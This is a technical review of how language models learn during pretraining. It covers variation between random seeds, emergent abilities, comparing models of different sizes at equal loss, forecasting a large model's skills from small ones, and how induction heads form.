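Van der Wal and colleagues examined what the models had learned internally using probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict some property, such as a word's part of speech, from a model's internal representations. They trained probes for seven properties, including sentence structure, names, sentiment and topic. At every model size, the probes began to improve around training step 1,000 and mostly levelled off by step 10,000. The location of the information within the representations kept shifting until about step 10,000 and then became steadier.

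The probe accuracy curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between model sizes, and van der Wal and colleagues conclude that small models are strongly indicative of larger ones. But this correlation pools all seven properties and all checkpoints. It would be high for any two models that improve over the same stretch of training and for which the same properties are easy, even if they learned two similarly difficult properties in opposite orders.

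Some of the shared timing may again come from the learning-rate schedule, since the amount the representations shift roughly follows it and peaks around step 2,000, when the warm-up ends. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* kept the optimizer settings fixed and changed only the order of the text. Its models went through the same phases in the same order but spent different numbers of steps in each.

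PolyPythias also compares the weights themselves. A statistical model assigned each checkpoint to one of five states, using summary figures such as the overall size and spread of the weights. The table gives the average step, in thousands, at which runs moved from one state to the next, and how much this varied between seeds. It leaves out the two unusual runs.

| Parameters | First change | Second | Third | Fourth |
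|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 5 ± 0.7 | 38 ± 3.5 | 72 ± 2.2 | 108 ± 2.7 |
| 31 million | 7 ± 0.7 | 42 ± 2.6 | 69 ± 2.1 | 104 ± 2.0 |
| 70 million | 6 ± 0.6 | 28 ± 3.1 | 58 ± 3.3 | 94 ± 2.5 |
| 160 million | 2 ± 0 | 18 ± 0.8 | 61 ± 1.5 | 100 ± 1.6 |
| 410 million | 18 ± 22.6 | 35 ± 24.1 | 73 ± 20.9 | 114 ± 4.9 |

In the four smaller sizes, runs with different seeds changed state within a few thousand steps of one another. The largest models were much less consistent, which is a problem for extrapolating from small models to large ones. The timing of these changes also doesn't closely match that of the changes near steps 1,000 and 10,000 in the other measurements.

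### Different answers behind the same score

Models trained with different seeds can go through the same phases and reach similar average scores, yet answer individual questions differently. Van der Wal and colleagues measured this with Cohen's kappa, which here compares the answers two models choose, whether right or wrong. Kappa peaked at about 0.7 near step 1,000, fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there until the end of training.

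Models agree most when they have learned least. The likely reason, according to van der Wal and colleagues, is that all the models begin with the same wrong answers. For example, a model that has learned only word frequencies will tend to choose whichever option contains the most common words, and so will every other model at that stage.

Fehlauer and colleagues found a similar rise and fall when they compared full probability distributions for five of the ten seeds at each size. It has four phases:

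1. Until about step 16, all the models give every token nearly the same probability, and their similarity barely changes.
2. From step 16 to step 256, they learn word frequencies and become much more alike.
3. From step 256 to step 2,000, they begin to use context, each in its own way, and move apart.
4. After step 2,000, they slowly become more alike again. Larger models do this faster, while the smallest end up about as far apart as they began.

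The loss fell throughout, so the models were getting better at prediction even as they moved apart.

An invented example shows how much disagreement a kappa of 0.5 allows. Suppose two runs each answer 1,000 questions with four options, and use the options equally often. They would match on 25% of questions by chance, so a kappa of 0.5 means that they match on 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 62.5%. The 1,000 questions could divide like this:

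| Outcome | Questions |
|---|---|
| Both right | 400 |
| Only run A right | 100 |
| Only run B right | 100 |
| Both wrong, same answer | 225 |
| Both wrong, different answers | 175 |

Runs A and B both score 50%, and their accuracy curves might be identical at every checkpoint, but run B gets wrong a fifth of the questions that run A has learned.

A run's answers at step 10,000 also have a kappa of only about 0.5 with its own final answers, so they predict those answers no better than another seed's answers do.

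*Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) reports that different seeds of the 14-million-parameter Pythia had similar learning curves for interpreting ambiguous words, but the attention heads that mattered most were in different layers. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) reports much the same for heads that attend to the previous token.

### Runs that go wrong

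The two unusual runs in PolyPythias, seeds 3 and 4 at 410 million parameters, had sudden spikes in the loss and ended with low accuracy. Their weights left the normal sequence of states long before their scores dropped. They entered the third state early, never reached the fourth in the usual way, and later fell back to earlier states.

Van der Wal and colleagues then tested whether small models could help identify such failures. They fitted the five-state model to runs of one smaller size, applied it to the 410-million-parameter runs, and used the time spent in each state to predict final accuracy. The predictions explained 96% to 97% of the variance in final accuracy when the states came from the 31-, 70- or 160-million-parameter runs, but only 18% when they came from the 14-million-parameter runs.

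This result has limited use. It covers only ten runs, and the two failed runs differ so much from the rest that a method can score well just by identifying them. The prediction also needs at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps, and by then a developer has already paid for most of the run.

Failed runs can be more common than two in fifty. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) trained eight language models with an ordinary recipe, changing only the starting weights and data order. Five reached perplexities between 19.0 and 19.7, and the other three ended at 21.6, 24.4 and 39.5. A researcher who trained only one of these models would have had a three-in-eight chance of studying a failed run, possibly without knowing it.

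It is harder to tell whether the starting weights or the data order causes the differences. PolyPythias includes extra 160-million-parameter models that were meant to vary only one of the two at a time. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) used them to study which kinds of text contribute most to learning at each stage, and found almost the same pattern across the models with supposedly different starting weights. However, *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports that these models all have the same starting weights and data order, and differ only because of a gradient left over from the first step. Their agreement therefore doesn't show that starting weights matter little.

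### Skills that only some seeds learn

For some skills, whether a model learns the skill depends on the seed. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 seeds for each model size. At many sizes, some runs did well and others did badly, with few in between.

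This matters for the debate about "emergent" abilities, which seem to appear suddenly once models reach a certain size. Such claims usually rest on one run per size. Suppose that a run which learns a skill scores 90%, a run which doesn't scores 0%, and larger models are more likely to learn it:

| Model | Chance of learning the skill | Average score | Most common score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 20% | 18% | 0% |
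| Second | 40% | 36% | 0% |
| Third | 60% | 54% | 90% |
| Largest | 80% | 72% | 90% |

The average rises steadily, but the most common score jumps from 0% to 90%. A researcher who trains one model of each size has a 54% chance of seeing a single clean jump, which might fall between any two neighbouring sizes, and a 39% chance of seeing some model lack the skill when a smaller one has it. Zhao and colleagues found that the most common score in the addition models also jumped at a certain size, while the share of runs scoring above 20% mostly grew gradually.

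A model can still be too small to learn a skill. Models with one layer never learned to add the longer numbers, however wide they were. The group of successful runs appeared abruptly at three layers, before models were large enough for most runs to succeed. So one failed run of a small model doesn't show that models of that size can't learn the skill.

Critics of emergence have argued that sudden jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring, which counts an answer as wrong even if 39 of its digits are correct. Zhao and colleagues checked this by using the highest loss on any token of the answer, which can change smoothly, and found that the runs still formed two groups.

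They found a similar split in Qwen2.5, a family of language models from Alibaba, on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Repeated pretraining would have cost too much, so they gave the last attention layer and the output layer new random weights and continued training, 80 times for each mixture of data. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the training text, some of the half-billion-parameter models scored near 0% and others 25% or more. Guessing would score 25%, so the seed mainly determined whether a model learned to answer in the required format. All the 1.5-billion-parameter models learned the format.

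Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked at when skills appear in the PolyPythias runs. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers, which some of the smaller models never learned to do. At 160 and 410 million parameters, the models from all ten seeds learned it, but at different training steps. Larger models learned it earlier on average.

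Within a run, the probability of the right answer rose abruptly when the model acquired certain attention patterns. Baherwani and colleagues copied those patterns into the checkpoint just before the jump and recovered most of the improvement. They mainly used one prompt per task, so the exact steps at which the jumps occurred depend on that prompt as much as on the skill, though they report that the findings also hold with several prompts.

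They also trained a small transformer to predict 16 binary digits, each of which depended on whether the sum of three particular input digits was odd or even. The model learned the output digits in sudden jumps, and different seeds learned them in different orders. All 16 follow the same kind of rule with the same number of inputs, so little in the task favors learning any of them first. Like the lack of a common order among image classifiers trained on artificial pictures, this result suggests that seeds agree on an order only when some items are clearly easier than others.

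### Which rule a model settles on

Two runs can also learn different rules that fit the training data equally well. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, trained small transformers to turn statements into questions, with 50 seeds for each version of the data. From "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", the model should produce "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" It can do this with either of two rules:

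- The linear rule moves the first auxiliary verb to the front.
- The hierarchical rule moves the auxiliary of the main clause, which is correct in English.

Both rules work on every question in the training data, but they give different results for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". The hierarchical rule produces "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?", while the linear rule produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" A model that always follows the hierarchical rule scores 100% on such sentences, and one that always follows the linear rule scores 0%.

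The training data also contained statements that the model only had to copy. When none of these statements had a clause in the middle, like "who doesn't sing" above, none of the 50 seeds learned the hierarchical rule. When all of them had one, most seeds learned it. With a mixture of the two kinds, some runs settled on the hierarchical rule, some settled on the linear rule, and others never settled and kept switching between high and low scores.

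The variety of sentence structures among the copied statements also mattered. With fewer than five, models memorized the structures. With 5 to 20 they were unstable, and with 50 or more they reliably settled on a rule. The developer's choice of data therefore affects both what a model learns and how much the seed matters.

The ordinary test scores didn't show these differences, because every run got 100% on sentences like those in training. If a run keeps switching, the time of its first success is also a poor measure of when it learned.

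A larger model doesn't necessarily remove the split. In Zhao and colleagues' version of this task, three-layer models mostly scored around 70%. Most six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored 0%. With the extra layers, the models applied a rule more consistently, but they didn't all apply the same rule.

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) gave an early demonstration of such differences in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. They fine-tuned 100 copies of the same pretrained BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All the copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the standard test, but their accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2% on pairs of sentences with subject and object swapped. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". The copies differed only in the random initial weights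 of the new classifier layer and the randomness of the batches, as *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes.

The pretraining seed can matter even more. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) pretrained 278 small transformers on statements about the relative positions of cities, then fine-tuned them on a new geometry task. The models' pretraining losses were within 5% of one another, but their accuracy on new combinations of cities ranged from 7% to 50%. Changing the fine-tuning seed usually had much less effect. Good results also depended on how starting weights and data order were paired, since neither did reliably well when combined with the weights or data order from another run.

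### Repeat runs above one billion parameters

Repeat runs are still rare at larger sizes, and most of them measure final scores rather than when models learn things. In the most detailed set, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained ten 7-billion-parameter models on 210 billion tokens, varying only the starting weights (*Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*). The standard deviation between seeds was below one percentage point on 11 of 13 benchmarks.

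Runs with similar scores can still differ on many individual questions, because most of the differences cancel out in the average. On ARC-Challenge, a set of 1,165 science questions, the standard deviation across seeds was 0.8 points. If changing the seed affected each question independently, one of two runs would be right and the other wrong on about 174 questions, or 15%.

The 2026 studies suggest the same thing but usually have only three seeds. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three ordinary 3-billion-parameter models differed by 0.5 points on the average of several benchmarks and by 1.6 points on the BLiMP grammar test. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) used three seeds for most of its models with 1.3 and 3.1 billion parameters. One of the three runs of a 1.3-billion-parameter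 configuration diverged, meaning that its training broke down.

More training may make real differences between architectures easier to see. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) found that benchmark scores varied greatly between eight seeds of 1.3-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens, even with a fixed data order. Changing the architecture affected scores less than changing the seed. The follow-up, *Physics of Language Models* (2026), trained models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters on at least ten times as much text, and the new architecture did better in every comparison. The text was also of higher quality, which may partly explain the result.

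In *Universality of LLM mechanisms across scale and diversity*, Smith, Reddy and Schwab followed variants of a 1.7-billion-parameter model that differed in starting weights, data order or the subset of data they were trained on. The variants' predictions became more alike as training went on. This convergence resembles the last phase that Fehlauer and colleagues found in smaller models.

Size alone reduces disagreement only slowly. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, measured disagreement by how much the loss falls when they combine several models' predictions. They found that it shrinks as a power of the number of parameters N:

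disagreement ∝ N^(−γ)

For DataDecide and Delphi, two model families with repeated seeds, γ was between about 0.15 and 0.20. A model ten times larger would therefore have about 30% to 37% less disagreement between seeds. Halving the disagreement would take a model at least 32 times larger. Disagreement shrank more slowly on tokens that were hard to predict.

### Reading a learning time from one run

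One run is a reasonable guide to broad phases, such as when a model begins to use context, but a much weaker guide to when a particular skill appears. Suppose models learn skill A at step 5,000 on average and skill B at step 7,000, and the two times vary independently across seeds, each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2,000 steps. In about 24% of runs, the model would learn B first. A researcher with one run could easily report the wrong order, and a second run with the opposite order wouldn't show that the average order is unstable.

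When repeat runs are too expensive, *Signal and Noise* (2025) proposes estimating noise from the variation between a run's last few checkpoints. This helps with scores that fluctuate around a stable value, but it can't show that other seeds would have ended in a different group, because a run that has settled on the linear rule may score 0% at every late checkpoint.

To describe more fully when a model learns a skill, a study would report the share of seeds that learn it and the spread of learning times among those seeds. Estimating that share well takes more runs than most studies have. If all ten seeds learn a skill, as with Baherwani and colleagues' number sequence at 160 million parameters, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level. If a study has only three seeds and all of them learn the skill, the rate could be as high as 63%.

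## Small and large language models compared at equal loss

Training steps are a poor basis for comparing models of different sizes, because their batch sizes often differ too. Meta's OPT models, which range from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, all trained on 300 billion tokens of the same text, but the smallest took 600,000 steps and the 13-billion-parameter model took 75,000.

After training on the same number of tokens, a larger model usually has a lower loss than a smaller one, so the two are not at the same stage of learning. With equal computation, the smaller model can have the lower loss because it trains on far more text. Researchers therefore usually compare models at equal validation loss, the loss on a fixed set of text held out of training.

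### Lining up two runs

In this invented example, two models of different sizes train on the same data.

| Tokens processed | Small model's loss | Large model's loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| 40 billion | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| 160 billion | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| 640 billion | 2.9 | 2.3 |

Suppose the small model learns plural agreement at 40 billion tokens, when its loss is 3.2. The large model reaches that loss at 10 billion tokens, so it should learn plural agreement then. Suppose the small model learns capital cities at 160 billion tokens, when its loss is 3.0. That loss is halfway between the large model's losses at its 10 and 40 billion token checkpoints. Over short stretches, loss falls roughly linearly with the logarithm of the token count, so the large model should reach 3.0 at about the geometric mean of the two counts, or 20 billion tokens. It would then need a quarter as many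 tokens as the small model to learn plural agreement, and about an eighth as many to learn capital cities.

The small model's loss never falls below 2.9. The large model reaches that loss after about 28 billion tokens, so the two can be compared at equal loss only over the first 4% of the large model's training run.

### Token by token, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters

Xia, Artetxe and colleagues (2022), in *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, tested whether OPT models at equal loss really make the same predictions. They took about 100,000 tokens from a collection of books, each with its preceding text, and recorded the perplexity of each token at the saved checkpoints of six model sizes. They then fitted a straight line to each token's record, from a chosen checkpoint j to the end of training:

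perplexity at checkpoint i / perplexity at checkpoint j ≈ α + β × (i − j)

The slope β sorts the tokens into three groups:

- Still learning: β is negative and statistically significant.
- Forgetting: β is positive and significant.
- Settled: there is no significant slope, and the first and last values are within 5% of the average.

Xia and colleagues interpret settled tokens as already learned. A token that a model never improves on would also count as settled, but most of the settled tokens were easy ones, such as prepositions, punctuation and the later parts of split words.

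Tokens that had settled in the 1.3-billion-parameter model after 10% of training had also settled in the larger models, but tokens that had settled in the 175-billion-parameter model were still improving in the smaller ones. This is what we would expect if the models learned in the same order and the larger ones had progressed further.

Forgetting followed a similar pattern. On tokens that the 1.3-billion-parameter model was forgetting, the larger models also got worse at first, but later improved again. On tokens that the largest model began to forget early on, the 13- and 30-billion-parameter models started to get worse only near the end of their training. Xia and colleagues could not find out what these tokens had in common.

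For each group of tokens, the curves for different model sizes mostly overlapped when plotted against validation perplexity instead of computation. However, the curves are averages over many tokens, so they don't show whether the models learned the tokens within a group in the same order.

Xia and colleagues also tested the checkpoints on 74 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-Bench, a large public collection of tests, with two worked examples in each prompt. They plotted average accuracy against training steps, tokens, computation and perplexity. Larger models were more accurate at equal steps or tokens, while smaller models, apart from the very smallest, were more accurate at equal computation. Models of different sizes had matching accuracy only at equal perplexity.

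Results on single tasks fluctuated much more, though they still roughly followed perplexity. On six tasks where ability seems to appear suddenly in large models, performance began to improve quickly once perplexity fell below 8. Xia and colleagues conclude that models of different sizes learn the same things in the same order. Their results and the comparison of two GPT-2 sizes on grammar at equal perplexity support this well for broad groups of tokens and tasks, but the evidence is weaker for individual items.

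### Where models of equal perplexity differ

About 40% of the tokens fit none of the three groups, mostly because their perplexity fluctuated too much. After 10% of training, the average perplexity of these tokens rose slightly and then fell in the three smaller models, while in the three larger ones it fell or stayed level. Each model had its own set of leftover tokens, so these averages don't compare the same tokens across sizes. The finding that models of different sizes share a path doesn't cover these tokens.

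Another exception came from a search for text that small models predict better than large ones. Such text was hard to find because larger models gave higher probabilities even to wrong answers and random tokens. Xia and colleagues therefore generated text by contrasting the 125-million-parameter model with the 30-billion-parameter one. At each position, they subtracted the large model's probability for each token from the small model's, discarded negative results and rescaled the rest. For example, a token with a probability of 0.3 in the small model and 0.1 in the large one gets a score of 0.2 before rescaling, while a token with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.5 is discarded.

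The generated texts were grammatical but odd, such as "Fortunately, the day wasn't all that great." Larger models assigned them lower probability. This was also true of model sizes not used to generate the texts and of models from another family, GPT-Neo. The smallest model kept getting better at predicting the texts throughout training, while the 1.3-billion-parameter model improved at first and then got worse. Even at the same validation perplexity, models of different sizes differed in how well they predicted these texts. Because the method searches for such differences, it shows that the models aren't identical but not how often they differ on ordinary text.

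### Abilities that begin below a certain loss

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng et al., 2024) proposed replacing size with loss, so that an ability is emergent if models with lower loss have it and models with higher loss don't.

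"Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective" compares models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, trained on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese, on 12 sets of questions. At equal loss, the three sizes had nearly the same scores. On eight of the sets, including general knowledge and reading comprehension, scores rose steadily from the start. On the other four, the models did no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve.

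The shared threshold is less surprising given that two of the four sets are the same math word problems in English and Chinese, and the other two are multiple-choice exams, one in each language. The value of 2.2 is also specific to this text and tokenizer, so the corresponding perplexity of 9 isn't comparable to the 8 that Xia and colleagues found.

Du and colleagues also trained 28 smaller runs from scratch, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters and up to 500 billion tokens. These runs mostly fell on the same curves, but they stayed close to chance on the four harder sets. A developer with only these 28 runs could have predicted scores on the other eight sets quite well, but would have seen no sign that scores on the harder four would ever improve.

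The LLaMA models, an earlier family from Meta, gave similar results, except that for the first 10% of its training, the 65-billion-parameter model did worse than smaller LLaMA models at the same loss. Du and colleagues had to read these numbers off published graphs, and they suspect that smoothing of the graphs caused the gap.

Du and colleagues disagree with Xia and colleagues about whether the thresholds are real. Xia and colleagues found that the perplexity of correct answers falls smoothly, even on tasks where accuracy jumps. Du and colleagues reply that wrong answers become more probable at the same time, so the smooth fall doesn't show that a model can tell right answers from wrong ones. They add that the Brier score, which sums the squared errors in the probabilities a model gives to the options, can also improve without the model knowing anything about the questions. With four options,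 a model that always puts all its confidence in A scores 1.5 on average, while one that gives each option 25% gets a better score of 0.75. On both exams, the Brier score got below 0.75 only once the loss had fallen below the threshold.

Du and colleagues trained each configuration once. Zhao and colleagues found that models of the same size learn some skills with some seeds and not with others, so the threshold may be a range of losses, and one run per size isn't enough to measure how wide it is.

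### Step-by-step agreement and curves of the same shape

Under some conditions, models of different sizes can be compared after equal numbers of training steps. A wider layer adds up more signals, so the same learning rate can change a wide network's outputs by a different amount than a narrow one's. The maximal update parametrization, or μP, adjusts the starting weights and learning rates to the width so that a training step has a similar effect at every width. In *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023) used μP to train networks of many widths without repeating data. The wide networks had nearly identical loss curves and gave nearly the same scores to individual test pictures and words throughout training.

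How wide a network must be to match wider ones depends on the task. On CIFAR-5m, a set of 5 million generated pictures, a width of 128 was enough for one pass through the data. Networks needed a width of about 512 for four passes through ImageNet, and about 4,000 for one pass through a collection of Wikipedia articles. On the harder tasks, narrow networks matched wide ones at first but gradually fell behind.

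While the loss curves of models of different sizes coincide, comparing the models at equal steps gives the same result as comparing them at equal loss. This may be why some circuits form at about the same token count in models of different sizes, and it helps to reconcile the step-by-step agreement with the OPT results.

Narrow networks differ from wide ones by more than random noise. Vyas and colleagues averaged the outputs of many narrow networks with different seeds, which removes most of the randomness, and the average still did worse than a single wide network. So late in training, averaging more seeds of a small model can't fully make up for its size.

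Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, found a regularity that lasts for the whole run. They trained transformers with 10 to 80 million parameters on chess games and on generated pictures, each for the number of tokens that makes the best use of computation at its size. They then rescaled the loss curves:

normalized loss at fraction x of training = (loss at x − L₀) / (final loss − L₀)

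L₀ is the estimated loss that no amount of training could remove. The rescaled curves for all model sizes fell onto a single curve. In runs where the learning rate decayed to zero, the curves for different sizes differed less for much of training than those from repeat runs of a single size.

Suppose that L₀ is 2.0 and a small model has a loss of 3.2 halfway through training and 3.0 at the end. Its normalized loss at the halfway point is (3.2 − 2.0) / (3.0 − 2.0) = 1.2. If a large model is on course to finish at 2.5, its loss halfway through should be 2.0 + 1.2 × (2.5 − 2.0) = 2.6.

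The reason is simple if loss follows the usual scaling law. With t tokens, p parameters and suitable units,

loss = L₀ + t^(−μ) + p^(−ν)

Computation is proportional to t × p. Minimizing the loss for a fixed amount of computation gives μt^(−μ) = νp^(−ν), so at the best stopping point t^(−μ) = r × p^(−ν), where r = ν/μ. Substituting this into the normalized loss gives

normalized loss at x = (r × x^(−μ) + 1) / (r + 1)

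The number of parameters cancels out of this formula, which fits runs with a constant learning rate. Other learning-rate schedules change the shape of the curve, but in the same way for every model size. Qiu and colleagues explain this with a model of the noise in training steps.

The match between curves is easily broken. In one test, training larger models slightly too long relative to smaller ones clearly separated the curves, though it barely worsened the scaling law. *Scaling with Collapse* (2025) found the same match in Celerity, a family of language models trained with a fixed number of tokens per parameter and optimizer settings tuned to suit that ratio. The curves of Meta's Llama 2 family, whose tokens per parameter vary, do not match.

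These curves show only loss. Halfway through training, the models in the example have losses of 3.2 and 2.6, so they probably have different skills even though their normalized losses are the same. Forecasters can use the shared curve to estimate when a large model will reach a given loss.

### The case against loss as a common clock

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from a study by Gadre and colleagues and found that scores on only 18 (39%) improved predictably as loss fell. Scores on the others jumped, fluctuated, got worse, rose and fell, or showed no trend.

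This is a serious problem for extrapolation but a weaker objection to comparing models at equal loss. "Predictably" here means close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. If every model improved abruptly on a task at a loss of 2.2, the task would fail that test, even though loss would be an excellent indicator of when models learn it. Some trends may also be missing because the range of models was too narrow. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one group of models showed no trend, while another group that covered a wider range of losses did.

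A more direct difficulty is that when models are trained on different data, a comparison at equal loss can depend on the validation text. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two web collections, C4 and RedPajama. At equal loss on C4, the RedPajama models did better on a test of conversational questions, but at equal loss on computer code, the C4 models did better.

Loss is therefore most reliable as a measure of a model's progress under fairly strict conditions. Du and colleagues kept the data, tokenizer and architecture fixed, and Xia and colleagues used one model family with the same data and similar training. Holding the data fixed may matter most. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Mayilvahanan and colleagues in which models with equal loss had equal abilities despite different architectures and even tokenizers, as long as the training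 data was the same. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) compared several ways of stretching limited text, at several model sizes, and found that all the runs fell on one curve of loss against average test scores.

Models with similar average scores can still differ in particular abilities. Li and Merrill's recurrent network and transformer had similar losses but differed on repeated sequences. The 2026 part of *Physics of Language Models* found that models of the same size could differ in retrieving information from only 500 tokens of background text, even when the difference did not show in standard benchmark averages. It concludes that pretraining loss indicates little about such skills. *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) found that openly released models with the same validation loss performed differently across tasks. It proposes weighting tokens by how much they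 matter for a particular ability.

When the same model is trained on the same data with different settings, the version with the lower loss won't necessarily learn more from later training. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) varied weight decay, a setting that pulls weights towards zero during training. One 1-billion-parameter model had a loss of 2.61 with weak decay and 2.71 with strong decay, but the strong-decay version did noticeably better on reasoning tasks after fine-tuning.

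Pachocki's proposal to compare developers' models by perplexity depends on the same assumption, under much looser conditions. On OpenAI's fixed set of code, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70. Using one test set avoids the problem of shifting validation text, but the forecast doesn't identify the abilities, because no smaller model has yet reached that loss.

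Developers also train models further after pretraining, which can add abilities without lowering the base model's loss. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated that when base-model perplexity stays the same, the scores of openly released reasoning models on an index of many benchmarks rose 52% as fast as those of the best open models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). Finished models may therefore gain an ability before their base models reach the loss threshold meant to warn of it.

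### Forecasting a large model's stages from a small one

Together, these studies suggest a procedure for predicting when a large model will learn particular skills, though each step can fail in its own way.

1. Train several small models with the data, tokenizer and architecture planned for the large one, using a few seeds per size and saving frequent checkpoints. Poor tuning can spoil the comparison from the start, because small models are very sensitive to their settings. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, about 8% of random settings came close to the best loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28% at 134 million.

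2. Choose a fixed validation text and measure every checkpoint's loss on it. If the text resembles only part of the training data, a model can move along this scale without improving at the skills in question. Repeating the analysis with a second text would show how much the choice matters.

3. For each skill, record the loss at which each small model learns it, and the share of seeds that learn it at all. Short tests and widely spaced checkpoints blur these values. If the seeds disagree, the forecast should be a range.

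4. Train a medium-sized model and check whether it learns the skills at the predicted losses. Skills that fail this check need a different predictor. Passing it is only partial evidence, since the large model may be much further from the medium one than the medium one is from the small ones.

5. Predict the large model's loss curve from a scaling law, or from the shared curve if the models meet its conditions. Fitting the law takes a lot of tuning. With 4 settings per size, *Small-Scale Experiments* found no visible law, and it needed 256 for an accurate one. Even then, small errors grow with extrapolation.

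6. Convert each skill's loss into a token count. Small errors in loss become large errors in time when the curve is nearly flat. In the table at the start of this section, the large model's loss falls by only 0.2 between 160 and 640 billion tokens, so predicting a loss 0.05 too low there would put the skill about 30% too early.

7. Compare the forecast with the large model's early checkpoints and correct the curve as training goes on. This can fix the dates of skills that the small models learned. It can't add skills that begin below the lowest loss any of them reached, and for those the developer has to test the large model directly.

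## Induction heads: when the same circuit forms in different models

Induction heads, which help a model repeat sequences from earlier in a text, tend to form after about the same number of tokens in models of every size within a family. If larger models learn more from each token, their circuits should form after less text, but induction heads mostly don't follow this pattern. Much of the similarity in timing seems to come from the models sharing the same batch size and training sequence length.

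### How an induction head works

At each position in a text, an attention head computes a query, a key and a value, each a list of numbers. It compares the current position's query with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, and converts the results into attention weights that add up to 1. It then averages the values using these weights and adds the result to the information stored at the current position, where later layers can use it.

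Suppose the text so far is A B ... A, where A and B are any two tokens. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe how two heads in different layers work together to predict B:

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it. At B's position, it adds the information that the preceding token was A.
2. In a later layer, the induction head computes its keys from this added information. Its key at B's position therefore represents A, even though the token there is B.
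3. At the second A, the induction head's query also represents A. It matches the key at B's position, so the head attends there.
4. The head copies B's identity to the current position, which makes B more probable as the next token.

An ordinary transformer needs at least two layers to form this circuit, because the key at B's position contains no information about A until a previous-token head in an earlier layer adds it. The circuit works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred in training.

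Olsson and colleagues saw signs of a different mechanism in GPT-2, in which the earlier head attends from the second A to the first A and copies its position, and the induction head then attends to the token after that position. So induction heads in two models can rely on different kinds of earlier heads.

Researchers usually identify induction heads by the prefix-matching score. They give the model a sequence of n random tokens followed by an exact repeat. For each token in the repeat, they measure how much attention the head pays to the token that came next the first time. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, define the score as

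score = (1/n) × Σ a(i, i − n + 1), summed over i from n + 1 to 2n

where a(i, j) is the attention weight from position i to position j. If n is 50, position 60 holds the same token as position 10, so the score counts the attention from position 60 to position 11. A head that always attends to the right place scores 1, while one that spreads its attention evenly over the text so far scores about 0.014. Random tokens prevent a head from scoring well just because it has learned common phrases.

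The prefix-matching score measures only where a head attends. Olsson and colleagues also require an induction head to raise the probability of the token it attends to. A few heads in their larger models had high scores but failed this second test.

### An early window in models of many sizes

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training, the largest with 40 layers and 13 billion parameters. In ordinary models with more than one layer, induction heads formed abruptly, roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens into training. For the small models, they also give a range of 1 to 3 billion tokens.

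In-context learning, the ability to use earlier text, improved sharply in the same window. Olsson and colleagues measured it as a model's loss on the 50th token of a text minus its loss on the 500th. The difference rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 and stayed there for the rest of training, regardless of the model's size. A difference of 0.4 means that the model typically gives the 500th token about 1.5 times the probability it gives the 50th.

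The models also got worse at predicting some tokens. In the opening of the first Harry Potter book, "Dursley" follows the first two uses of "Mrs", and "Potter" follows the third. The loss on "Potter" rose during the window, as we would expect if the model had begun to copy the word that had followed "Mrs" earlier.

To test whether induction heads cause the improvement in in-context learning, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that an attention key could include information about the previous token, which makes the previous-token head unnecessary. One-layer models, which otherwise never show the improvement, now did, and two-layer models showed it earlier. Removing the induction heads from small attention-only models eliminated almost all in-context learning. For large models, the evidence is mainly that induction heads and the improvement appear together.

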